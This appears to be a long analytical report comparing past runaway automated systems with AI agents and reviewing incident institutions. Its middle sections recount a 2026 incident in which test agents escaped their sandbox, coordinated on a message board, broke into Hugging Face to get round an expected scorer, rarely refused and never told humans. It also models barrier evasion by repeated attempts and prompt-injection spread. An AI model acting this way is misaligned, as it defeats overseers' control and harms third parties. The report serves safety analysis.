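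The strongest part of the analogy is that war has no circuit breaker. In 2010 the exchange could pause trading because everyone trading there had to accept its rules, but armies at war have no such common authority. Neither Scharre nor Maas estimates how probable a flash war is, and the financial cases can't be used to estimate it, since they show only that fast automated systems can trigger each other.

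### Sound parts that fail together

The flash crash also appeals to writers who think that testing each part cannot make a system safe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common score for a model's accuracy, adopts Leveson's view that accidents can happen when no component has failed, and adds that people routinely overlook this with AI systems. If that is right, a model's high score is weak evidence that the hospital or power station using it is safe.

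Maas reaches a stronger conclusion by applying Perrow's theory of normal accidents. He argues that many AI systems are opaque, fast and tightly linked to other systems, and that the organisations running them pursue goals besides safety, often while competing with rivals. He thinks such systems may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation, and calls these accidents an "inevitability".

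The claim that accidents are inevitable is weaker than it sounds, because it covers accidents of any size and sets no time limit. Maas would need failure rates to show that AI is worse than nuclear power, and he gives none. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) only expresses the hope that someone may one day turn theories like Perrow's into quantitative principles for AI.

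Scharre cites studies in which ordinary software had 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and the most rigorous testing reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even at the lower rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. The space shuttle's programmers removed almost all errors, but they had only about 500,000 lines to check, and their method would be impractical for much larger programs. These figures make some surprises very likely, but they do not give the rate of accidents, because most software errors never do any harm.

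Maas also suspects that AI will give few warnings, because people may not recognise a near miss in a system they cannot understand. This part of his argument now looks weaker, because by 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both published accounts of models that broke out of their limits. The older cases suggest a different worry, that people will get warnings and fail to act on them, as Knight Capital and AECL did.

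Other writers apply the argument to groups of AI agents. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) suggest that agents could enter feedback loops like those among trading programs in 2010. They add that agents could be worse because those built on the same underlying model may share its weaknesses, and because an agent may start other agents, so that stopping the original is not enough. They wrote that nobody could yet reliably detect when an agent had started others.

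Scharre illustrates a shared weakness with eight F-22 fighters that crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. All their onboard computers shut down. Nobody had tested the software for that crossing. The aircraft survived, but Scharre calls the incident nearly a catastrophic loss.

One of Chan's co-authors, Lewis Hammond, led a longer report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). It sorts failures among agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and also uses the flash crash to show how interacting systems can become unstable. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues state the general claim: "Individually safe agents can compose into unsafe systems." They are mainly concerned with attackers, and they acknowledge that the threats they describe have not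 yet been widely observed. The flash crash makes their claim credible, since the fund company's program and the arbitrageurs each did something reasonable. But AI agents can do far more than the traders' programs, which could only buy, sell or withdraw, so the crash is a poor guide to which failures will occur.

### From slow adoption to sudden failure

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, looks for a historical precedent for each of six kinds of catastrophe. The flash crash is the precedent for "gradual loss of control", in which small disruptions weaken society until some event triggers a disaster. Markets had moved to automated trading over several years before the collapse, which took minutes. Chin concludes that a catastrophe does not require a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

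The flash crash shows that a system people adopted slowly can fail quickly, but it fits the rest of Chin's scenario badly. In that scenario, AI displaces human workers until people cannot afford basic needs and lose their autonomy. After the flash crash, the market soon recovered and people kept control of the rules, and Chin concedes that no one lost their life or autonomy. Because the scenario requires lasting dependence, a better precedent would be a system that people wanted to switch off but could not do without.

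Chin's precedent for a sudden AI takeover is the Chilean military coup of 1973, in which people deliberately seized power. None of the runaway systems in this report took control from anyone for longer than a few hours or days, so Chin understandably used a different kind of case.

### Whether the cases are about AI

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), Yampolskiy and Spellchecker expect AI failures to become steadily more frequent and more serious. But they leave out accidents with software and industrial robots because these did not result from the system's intelligence. They count only mistakes in the abilities that an AI is supposed to have, such as learning the wrong lesson from its training data. That standard rules out most of the precedents, including the Therac-25, Ariane 5 and Knight Capital.

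They do not keep to the standard. Their list of 16 failures includes the flash crash, which they attribute to "complex AI stock trading software", although the program that sold the futures followed a one-line rule. It also includes the Soviet false alarm of 1983 and a factory robot that killed a man. They concede that on the broadest definition any program with an "if statement" is a simple AI. Ten of the 16 failures date from 2015 and 2016, which they read as an exponential trend, but a list made in 2016 would naturally favour recent events. The ten also include a failure as minor as a Go program losing one game.

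Bugs in conventional programs are weak evidence about how a trained model will come to misjudge a situation. They are much better evidence about what happens after a failure, because an order to sell does the same damage whether a bug or a bad judgement produced it. The difference between bugs and misjudgements therefore undermines arguments from these cases about how often AI will go wrong, but not arguments about speed and identical copies.

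Some writers make the cases look more like AI than they were. Hurst (2025), in *Recurrent Challenges in Autonomous Systems*, a self-published paper, invents a prompt and a train of thought for each historical system, as if it were a modern AI model. Knight's program gets the instruction to maximise daily returns and reasons its way to trading as fast as possible. The real program had no such goal and simply did not count its trades. Hurst's version turns a missing stopping condition into a badly chosen objective, which is a different fault with different remedies. (Whether an AI agent's ability to adapt makes the comparison fail altogether is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

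### Ordinary safety engineering

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will cause accidents but deny that these accidents need a special theory. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread gradually through the economy, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations and rules change slowly. They think this leaves time to apply familiar methods such as fail-safes, circuit breakers, monitoring and strict limits on what a system may do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* takes a more pessimistic view of AI in general but also concludes that defence in depth, staged deployment and testing should greatly reduce accidents if developers use them properly.

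The historical cases support this view of the remedies, since independent circuits, order limits and staged releases were well-known methods that would have prevented much of the harm. But AECL, Knight and CrowdStrike had not used them, so the cases are also evidence against assuming that companies will. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, takes a position between the two camps. He asks whether catastrophic errors with AI are inevitable, and answers that in high-risk uses the people and the AI must together work as a high-reliability organisation, a standard few organisations have ever met.

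The published replies to the optimistic view mostly concern testing and competition. Arnold and Toner argue that modern AI systems have too many possible states to test exhaustively, and that checking a sample of a system's decisions reveals little about extreme cases. They also doubt that pressure from customers will make companies careful enough. Maas partly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about slow uses. He notes that when an algorithm advises on prison sentences, courts act slowly enough for people to find errors, at least for now, and that everyone involved in healthcare and transport wants the system to be safe. He thinks neither point holds in war or in contests between computer systems, where the slower side loses.

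The disagreement is therefore limited to fast, competitive settings and how soon AI will work in them with little supervision. Chin's reading of the flash crash partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, since years of gradual adoption did not lead anyone to install trading pauses for individual shares before they were needed. Regulators added them after the crash. Ordinary safety engineering usually advances this way, which works well if the first large accident is survivable.

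### The missing global catastrophe

The most obvious objection to these precedents is that no runaway system has come close to causing a global catastrophe. Chin defines a catastrophic risk as one of several million deaths or severe disruption of the world order. The deadliest runaway in this report, MCAS, killed 346 people, so a catastrophe that killed several million would be roughly ten thousand times deadlier. Selection effects weaken the objection a little, but only for disasters that would have left few people to record them.

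Dietterich argues that past failures may understate the harm of future ones, because software errors can do only as much damage as the equipment the software controls allows. Dietterich compares this to an angry man, who can hurt few people with his fists but more with technology. This is a sound argument that severity could rise as people hand over more control, but it relies on a forecast about what AI will control. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker go further and claim that a single failure of a superintelligent system could leave no chance of recovery. This claim follows from their assumptions about superintelligence, and none of the 16 failures on their list supports it.

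Others think a small accident could start a large war. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, considers an accident at sea one of the most likely triggers of a conflict between the United States and China. It notes that naval forces depend on navigation software like that of the USS *John S. McCain*, an American destroyer that crashed in 2017. Arnold and Toner imagine an automated missile defence system that mistakes glare over the Bering Strait for missile launches and fires interceptors, and Chinese commanders mistake the interceptors for an attack.

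Arnold and Toner based their story partly on the 1983 false alarm, in which the computers could only warn Petrov. In the story, the system fires by itself, and this change causes the catastrophe. The 1983 case makes the false reading believable, but the danger depends on whether a government would let software launch weapons without human approval, which cannot be inferred from past false alarms.

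Critics say that people who make such forecasts mistake projections for data, because there is no record of how autonomous weapons behave in a crisis. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, calls this concern legitimate but replies that American defence planners have long relied on evidence-based prediction. This reply justifies planning for a flash war but doesn't show that one is likely, since planners have also prepared for many wars that never happened.

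## Fixed programs and adaptive AI agents

In 2017, registering a single web address stopped the WannaCry worm, because every copy checked for that address before spreading. Most of the runaway programs in the earlier cases could do only the few things their programmers had written into the code, so blocking those things was enough to stop them. An AI agent starts with a task and works out the steps as it goes. When a step fails, it can read the error message and try something else, so blocking one method may not stop it.

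In Fortune's *A new AI-powered computer worm* (2026), the security specialist McGraw says that earlier worms each relied on one particular bug, while an AI-driven worm can pick a target and try any bug it finds. The Morris worm is a partial exception because it had four ways into a computer, but Morris chose all four before he released it.

### Three hundred attempts

Suppose a barrier, such as a network filter, stops 99 of every 100 attempts to get past it. If an agent makes n attempts that succeed or fail independently, each with probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

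1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.01 and 300 attempts, this comes to about 95%.

| Attempts | Agent using a new method each time | Program repeating one method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 1% |

The program in the last column gains nothing from persistence because it repeats one method, so its 300th attempt against this barrier has the same result as its first. A worm can still gain by trying its method on many machines, and an agent can also gain by trying different methods on the same machine.

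To keep the agent's chance below 5% over 300 attempts, the barrier would have to stop all but one attempt in about 5,800. Adding a second barrier of the original strength reduces the chance to 3% if the agent has to beat both in the same attempt. If the agent can instead beat the first barrier, keep what it has gained, and start on the second, it has about an 80% chance of getting past both within 300 total attempts.

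Real attempts are not fully independent, which can greatly lower the 95% figure. Suppose nine barriers in ten have no flaw, and an agent finds the flaw in the tenth on one attempt in ten. A single attempt on a randomly chosen barrier still has a 1% chance of success, but 300 attempts on the same barrier have only a 10% chance, because no number of attempts will get past the nine sound barriers. Copies of one model also tend to try similar things. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a study of AI agents that trade shares, cites a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Forecasting is a different task from getting past a barrier, but 300 attempts by copies of one model are probably also equivalent to far fewer than 300 independent ones.

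Dependence between attempts can also help the agent, because the agent can learn from its failures and have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first. Agents that communicate can share what worked. The formula shows how quickly repeated attempts can turn a small weakness into a large one, but it can't give the odds of getting through any real barrier.

People also adapted older malware while it was spreading, as with the new version of WannaCry that used a different web address. By the usual account, the creators of Conficker, a 2008 worm, responded when defenders began to register the addresses its copies contacted for updates. The early versions generated 250 possible addresses a day, and a later one generated 50,000. But a person had to write each new version, and defenders could use the weeks this took.

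### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face is the closest thing to a real test of the adaptiveness argument. There are two detailed accounts of it, OpenAI's own technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI without payment from it, though OpenAI could redact what they published. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much text to read, and relied heavily on one of the models involved in the incident to analyse them. They list this as a limitation, because the model made errors and might have been too charitable to the agents.

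OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to attack a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. The company had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sealed environments without direct Internet access, but they got out through a shared server that supplied software packages. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

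Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898, there were 198 (22%) that no model had solved in many attempts, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Like MCAS with a broken sensor, an agent with an impossible task can never reach its stopping condition, but these agents looked for other ways to pass.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
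|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the Internet through the package server | An internal team noticed unauthorised messages and Internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the server | OpenAI staff investigated an alert and decided that the test could go on |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server until it stopped working | OpenAI took it offline, cancelled the agents' passwords and blocked the routes they had used |
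| 7–9 July | Found a new way to exchange messages and a different flaw that gave Internet access | OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Found exposed Hugging Face passwords and broke into its systems | Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July |
| 19–20 July | Regained control of the package server | OpenAI investigated an alert, linked its agents to the break-in and stopped the tests |

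The repairs of 5 and 6 July are the best available test of whether one patch is enough. They closed the routes that agents had used, but agents were back on the Internet within about a day of the restart. This supports the adaptiveness argument, although all the evidence comes from one complicated server with several undiscovered flaws. The agents had also had practice, because OpenAI trained the research model while agents could already reach the Internet and leave each other messages. OpenAI found that probing of the surroundings became more common during training because it sometimes earned a reward.

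On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained control of the server using keys and code that earlier agents had left there. OpenAI concludes that companies need several independent safeguards, so that agents have to get past all of them simultaneously. But its own agents got past the limits one at a time over several days, and a second barrier adds much less protection when agents can do that.

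OpenAI stopped the agents by blocking the test from running, removing the package server from the environment, and, by 25 July, ending all use of the research model. Because the agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, it could turn them off without first finding every flaw they had used.

### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help on the package server, where other agents could see it. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part, and they had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

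Wijk and colleagues found that these agents achieved things that a single agent probably could not have. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents persuaded those near the end of their computing budgets to run experiments that would probably ruin their own results but produce information for the group. Agents developed rules for pausing or vetoing an action, and some began to sign messages cryptographically after one had accidentally impersonated another. The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when none replied.

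On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face passwords left exposed on the Internet and posted them on the board. The next morning it found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in, and about 700 eventually took part. The attack grew because messages redirected agents that were already running, all of them started by OpenAI, whereas a worm grows by copying itself.

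The two accounts differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI emphasises the agents' search for solutions to the test, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Wijk's team used an AI classifier to label 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer and 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts. Such claims about motive come from the reasoning text that the models wrote as they worked.

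The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret string for any task. They did not submit it because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents broke into a company partly to get around this expected check. OpenAI used no such scorer, so they could have passed without attacking anyone.

### Two days inside, nine days to an explanation

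The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers at about 16:00 UTC on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from one compromised process to administrator-level access on several of the company's computer clusters. The last action that Hugging Face could reconstruct came at 14:14 on 13 July, about 46 hours after the first command. The agents got most of their access in less than a third of the time it took to stop them.

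Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI tools with flagging the intrusion and says that other AI tools did reconstruction work in hours that would usually have taken days. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents only on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began. An alert about an attack on OpenAI's own systems, not on Hugging Face, led it to make the link. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

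The attack had greatly weakened before Hugging Face locked the agents out. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended them. If so, this limit was due to luck, like several of those on the older runaways. The remaining agents did not adapt especially well. When their passwords stopped working, one concluded that the service was overloaded and waited for it to recover.

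The agents did little harm compared with the access they gained. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to be related to the tests. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or software, though it had to rebuild machines and replace many passwords. One of its employees told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

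### The comparison with the Morris worm

Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), called the break-in the most consequential hack since the Morris worm, according to Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026). Schneier, a security expert, asked how the two differed, since the worm was "also an experiment that escaped the lab". In both cases the people responsible do not seem to have wanted the damage, and the programs drew attention by overloading a computer. The agents' heavy use of the package server took it offline on 4 July, which led OpenAI to discover the June break-in.

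The comparison is weaker in other respects. Morris deliberately released his worm on a network that belonged to other people, whereas OpenAI was trying to contain its agents. The worm spread regardless of what was on the machines it reached and slowed thousands of them down, but the agents picked out one company because it was likely to hold files they could use. The law under which Morris was convicted also fits the agents' case poorly, because it covers intentional access, and no person seems to have intended the agents' access.

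Joyce almost certainly did not mean that the damage was the worst since 1988, because NotPetya cost companies billions of dollars. The OpenAI incident is more important for what it suggests about future attacks. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have done around $100 billion of damage. It argues that the hardest part of making a destructive worm is developing a first-rate exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. Both attacks used leaked exploits that the NSA had developed. OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws themselves, so that obstacle may be getting smaller.

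The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives a more skeptical account, arguing that only the speed and autonomy were new and that familiar precautions, such as limited permissions and passwords that expire quickly, still apply. This seems right about the individual steps, many of which relied on exposed passwords. But the agents keep looking for any place where someone forgot to apply those precautions.

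The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* takes the term in its title from Perrow. OpenAI's own explanation fits the term fairly well, since the company blames an unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But Perrow excluded accidents in which people had made large, avoidable mistakes. OpenAI's staff had found the message board in June and evidence of an administrator-level break-in on 5 July, and the company restarted its tests two days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the message board's significance.

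### Four hundred traders with one reaction

AI agents can also fail because they behave too much alike. Wang and Saxena gave three AI models a shareholding to manage and showed them a fake headline. All three sold everything, and they did so again when shown the fake press release that had cut Emulex's value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000.

The researchers then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made decisions the way these models had. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each agent sold its whole holding in a single order and the orders arrived at almost the same time. The effect was milder without an attacker, but when the model tended to sell as prices fell, 400 agents still deepened a crash the size of the 2010 one from 9.2% to 17.3%.

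The number 400 depends on the size of the simulated market, so it does not show how many agents would be dangerous in a real market. The experiment is better evidence about safeguards. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline. Automatic halts and loss limits placed outside the AI model removed both effects. None of the 15 published trading designs the researchers reviewed described a halt that worked without waiting for the model's answer, and none of the seven with public code enforced a limit on losses or positions outside the model. Knight Capital had a similar gap in 2012.

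These agents could presumably have adapted to new information, but they reacted so similarly that the market behaved as if it contained many copies of one fixed program.

Wang and Saxena also compare harmful messages that pass between agents with computer worms. An agent that reads a message with hidden instructions may follow them and repost the message for others. Using published success rates, Wang and Saxena calculate that one compromised agent could start an outbreak in a channel with ten readers, even if the agents ran on the model that best resisted such instructions. If an outbreak requires each compromised agent to infect more than one other on average, as with an ordinary worm, a success rate above 10% would be enough with ten readers. An ordinary software patch would not stop such an outbreak, because it does not depend on a flaw in ordinary software, but a filter that recognised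 the message might.

### Orders, refusals and costs

An agent's flexibility can also make it easier to stop, because agents can respond to instructions and Slammer could not. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products, and in preliminary results the agents attacked systems outside their task less than 1% as often. Instructions are still not a dependable barrier. The original test had already told agents to use only the specified flaw, and they put enormous effort into getting round that rule. The incident also does not show whether they would have obeyed an order to stop, because OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

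Some agents noticed that they were doing harm. One recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's running machines but did not, writing that this would be a serious ethical risk. It still kept using the stolen passwords. When an agent asked the board whether it could e-mail a researcher to request access to private data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent accepted this.

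Refusals like these were rare. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none of them did so. The agents' restraint, which a worm lacks, probably limited the damage, but it mostly affected how they carried out the attack and rarely whether they joined it.

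Agents also need far more computing than a worm does. *Adaptive agentic worms are here*, a forum post, cites an outside estimate that the Hugging Face attack would have cost $200,000 to $1 million at retail prices, or roughly $300 to $1,400 for each of the 700 agents. Its own guess is that a system designed for the purpose could do it for $1,000 to $10,000.

Size also limits how fast an AI agent could spread. Slammer was 404 bytes, while a capable AI model takes up many gigabytes. Copying a 20-gigabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take nearly three minutes, about nineteen times Slammer's initial doubling time. An agent worm could keep its model on a central computer instead, but then defenders could stop every copy by shutting that computer down.

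Cost may stop being much of a limit on deliberate attacks. The security company ReversingLabs describes a paper on a worm that runs its AI model on machines it has already taken over, so that "the attacker's marginal cost per new infection is zero." Cost can still limit accidents, because the company running the agents normally pays for them and can set a budget.

Agents also get stuck in loops. An agent may retry a command that cannot succeed, or two agents may keep answering each other's messages, like the automatic e-mail replies of two colleagues on holiday. The cost of such a loop can grow faster than its length, because many agents send the model the whole history of the task at every step. If each step adds s tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), the total that the model reads over n steps is

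s × n(n + 1) / 2

At 500 tokens a step, 100 steps use about 2.5 million tokens and 1,000 steps use about 250 million, so a loop ten times as long costs about a hundred times as much. Programs can reduce the cost by storing or shortening the history. A fixed cap on steps or spending ends the loop even if no one has diagnosed it. OpenAI's agents also had budgets, but some budgets were large enough for the agents to run for several days.

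## Institutions built after the failures and their fit for AI

A spending cap can end an AI agent's loop, but someone has to require the cap, check that it works, and find out afterwards why the agent needed it. After several of the earlier failures, governments or industries set up rules and organisations to do this kind of work, and their records help in judging what an institution for AI incidents could do. The five most important points are whether companies must report incidents, whether someone independent investigates, who can halt the system, how quickly they do so, and whether everyone defines an incident the same way.

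### Emergency response teams

After the Morris worm, the Pentagon's research agency and a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), largely by informal agreement. The Defense Department announced it on 6 December 1988, and the first call came that night. Slayton and Clarke (2020) write in *Trusting Infrastructure* that CERT had found four part-time workers by the end of its first week, and that some early staff had no computer security experience. The staff answered the phone around the clock and passed technical questions to experts.

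CERT could not give orders, so it depended on people's willingness to report break-ins. William Scherlis, recalling its founding in Communications of the ACM, said the aim was a place where institutions could safely share information they might not want to make public. The need for sharing became clear in 1989, when several groups analysed a new worm separately and small errors in their work hid the fact that they were all studying the same program.

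In 1990 CERT and ten other teams formed a network, later called the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). New members needed a nomination from an existing member and the approval of two-thirds of the steering committee. By 1996 FIRST had 59 members, 42 of them American and 23 companies, and its leaders worried that trust among a small group of colleagues would not survive such growth. When the Melissa virus spread around the world in 1999, FIRST took almost four days to collect and summarise its members' reports.

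European teams tried a central coordinator, but it closed in 1999, partly because its members disagreed about whether it should handle incidents or only pass on messages. They replaced it with a service that checked whether new teams followed good practice. By 2006 the service had listed 92 teams and accredited 48. A common format for incident reports became an Internet standard only in December 2007, and it allowed so many options that teams had to agree separately on how to fill it in before they could use it.

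Slayton and Clarke conclude that security advisories and software patches became global, while much of the trust stayed regional. The network had some successes. CERT and the Danish police helped catch two hackers who had tried to break into NASA's computers, and Chinese, Japanese and Korean teams held a joint drill in 2004, although hackers from China and Korea often attacked Japanese sites. But the network could do little about the fastest worms, since Slammer reached most of its targets before anyone could have phoned CERT. The Foundation for American Innovation infers from this history that people should start building similar communities for AI agents now, because such communities take a long time to build.

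### Market safeguards

Market rules rely less on trust. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to run automatic checks that block mistaken or duplicate orders and any that exceed the firm's limits. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* quotes the rule's purpose as protecting the broker, other traders and "the stability of the financial system". According to Mondaq, the rule took effect in 2011, before Knight failed in August 2012.

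The SEC's penalty was under 3% of what the error had cost Knight, so it can't have given the firm much more reason to be careful. The weakness seems to have been that each firm designed and certified its own controls, and nobody outside Knight tested Knight's before the loss. A year later, a faulty program at Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders in under an hour. By the usual account, Goldman had automatic blocks, but employees lifted some of them.

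Exchanges introduced price bands in 2013, in response to the flash crash, to keep a share from trading far from its recent average price. For large companies the band is normally 5% either way, and if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. A separate rule halts the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

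The price bands worked badly on 24 August 2015. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many funds that hold baskets of shares fell much further than the shares themselves, because traders could not value a basket while some of its shares were paused or had not yet opened. A pause that protected one security therefore made others harder to price. The exchanges later changed how they reopen a paused share.

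The market-wide halt did better in March 2020, when the pandemic triggered it four times in eight trading days. Trading restarted each time without a collapse, and the S&P 500 never reached the 13% threshold. Prices still fell, for good reasons, and the index ended 16 March down 12%. An industry working group concluded that the halts had worked as intended, though it was reviewing its own industry's rules. The contrast with 2015 suggests that stopping everything together is safer than stopping linked parts one by one.

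Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), adopted in 2014, covers the computers of exchanges, clearing houses and some large trading platforms. These firms must test their systems, notify the SEC immediately of serious failures and intrusions, and follow up in writing within 24 hours. The regulation does not cover ordinary brokers, so it would not have applied to Knight. The duty to report immediately does not always prevent delays. In 2021 the New York Stock Exchange's owner spent four days assessing an intrusion before deciding that it was minor, and later paid $10 million for not telling the SEC immediately.

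### Mandatory standards for the grid

The grid's reliability rules were voluntary in 2003, so nobody could fine FirstEnergy for its overgrown trees. The investigators' first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory. Congress did so in 2005, and the first 83 standards took effect in June 2007, almost four years after the blackout. The reliability council NERC writes and enforces the standards under a federal regulator's oversight, with penalties that could originally reach $1 million a day for each violation. Many of the standards address causes of the blackout, including trees near lines, untrained operators, and relays that mistake an overload for a short circuit.

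The eastern grid has not had another blackout as large as the one in 2003. This is weak evidence that the standards work, because such blackouts were already rare. The standards' main limitation is that they can leave out a known danger, as they did in Texas. After a freeze shut down power plants there in 2011, federal investigators recommended protecting equipment against the cold, but no mandatory standard followed. In February 2021 another freeze left more than 4.5 million homes and businesses without power, and over 200 people died. The operators had clear authority to cut off customers, and they used it. By the usual account, they came within minutes of losing the whole Texas grid.

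### Accident investigation and certification

Aircraft accident investigation separates finding the cause from assigning blame. Under international rules that date from 1951, the country where an aircraft crashes investigates, the countries that built and registered it take part, and a preliminary report is due within 30 days. American operators must notify the NTSB immediately. The NTSB cannot fine anyone or change a rule, and the law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so witnesses have less reason to hide things. Since 1976 NASA has also run a confidential scheme through which pilots and others can report near misses, and the FAA normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days.

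The 737 MAX case shows that good investigation is not enough if the regulator hesitates. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the fault. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction, and grounded it only on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and later than most other countries.

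Congress reformed certification in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose details of safety-critical systems to the FAA, which also approves the company employees who certify designs on its behalf. The law ordered a review of the assumptions about how quickly pilots respond, which had been central to Boeing's mistaken rating of MCAS. It is too early to tell how well the reforms work, since few new designs have gone through the process. When a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day, faster than it had acted after the MCAS crashes, but a hole in the fuselage is easier to recognise than a software fault.

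Medical devices have weaker versions of the same safeguards. Since 1990, American hospitals have had to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, which they did not have to do when the Therac-25 was in use. An international standard for medical software, IEC 62304, requires more checking where a failure could do more harm.

### What exists for AI

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act sets deadlines, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

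In the United States, state laws impose the binding duties. According to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the rules, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary measures, such as the nonbinding White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026. The accord endorses independent auditors and safeguards against unintended actions by models, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which cites Bloomberg.

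The tone changed in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. The model was supposed to use a practice form, but the form had failed to load. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, then told developers they must report such incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that nobody had specified how the government would monitor compliance or what the penalty would be.

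A week later, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists measures such as restricting agents to approved network addresses, planning shutdowns in advance, and preserving models and logs for investigators.

Several official inquiries are also under way. International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) reported a Senate investigation of OpenAI in September, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Shorouk News writes that the Federal Trade Commission has taken steps toward legal action over product safety. These inquiries may uncover a lot, but they are meant to find violations or prepare new laws, whereas NTSB investigations are meant to explain accidents.

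| | Duty to report | Independent investigation | Power to halt | Speed | Shared definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency response teams | None at first | Not required | None | Hours to days | Partial |
| Market safeguards | Immediate for exchanges, not for most brokers | By the SEC, which also punishes | Automatic | Seconds | Numerical limits |
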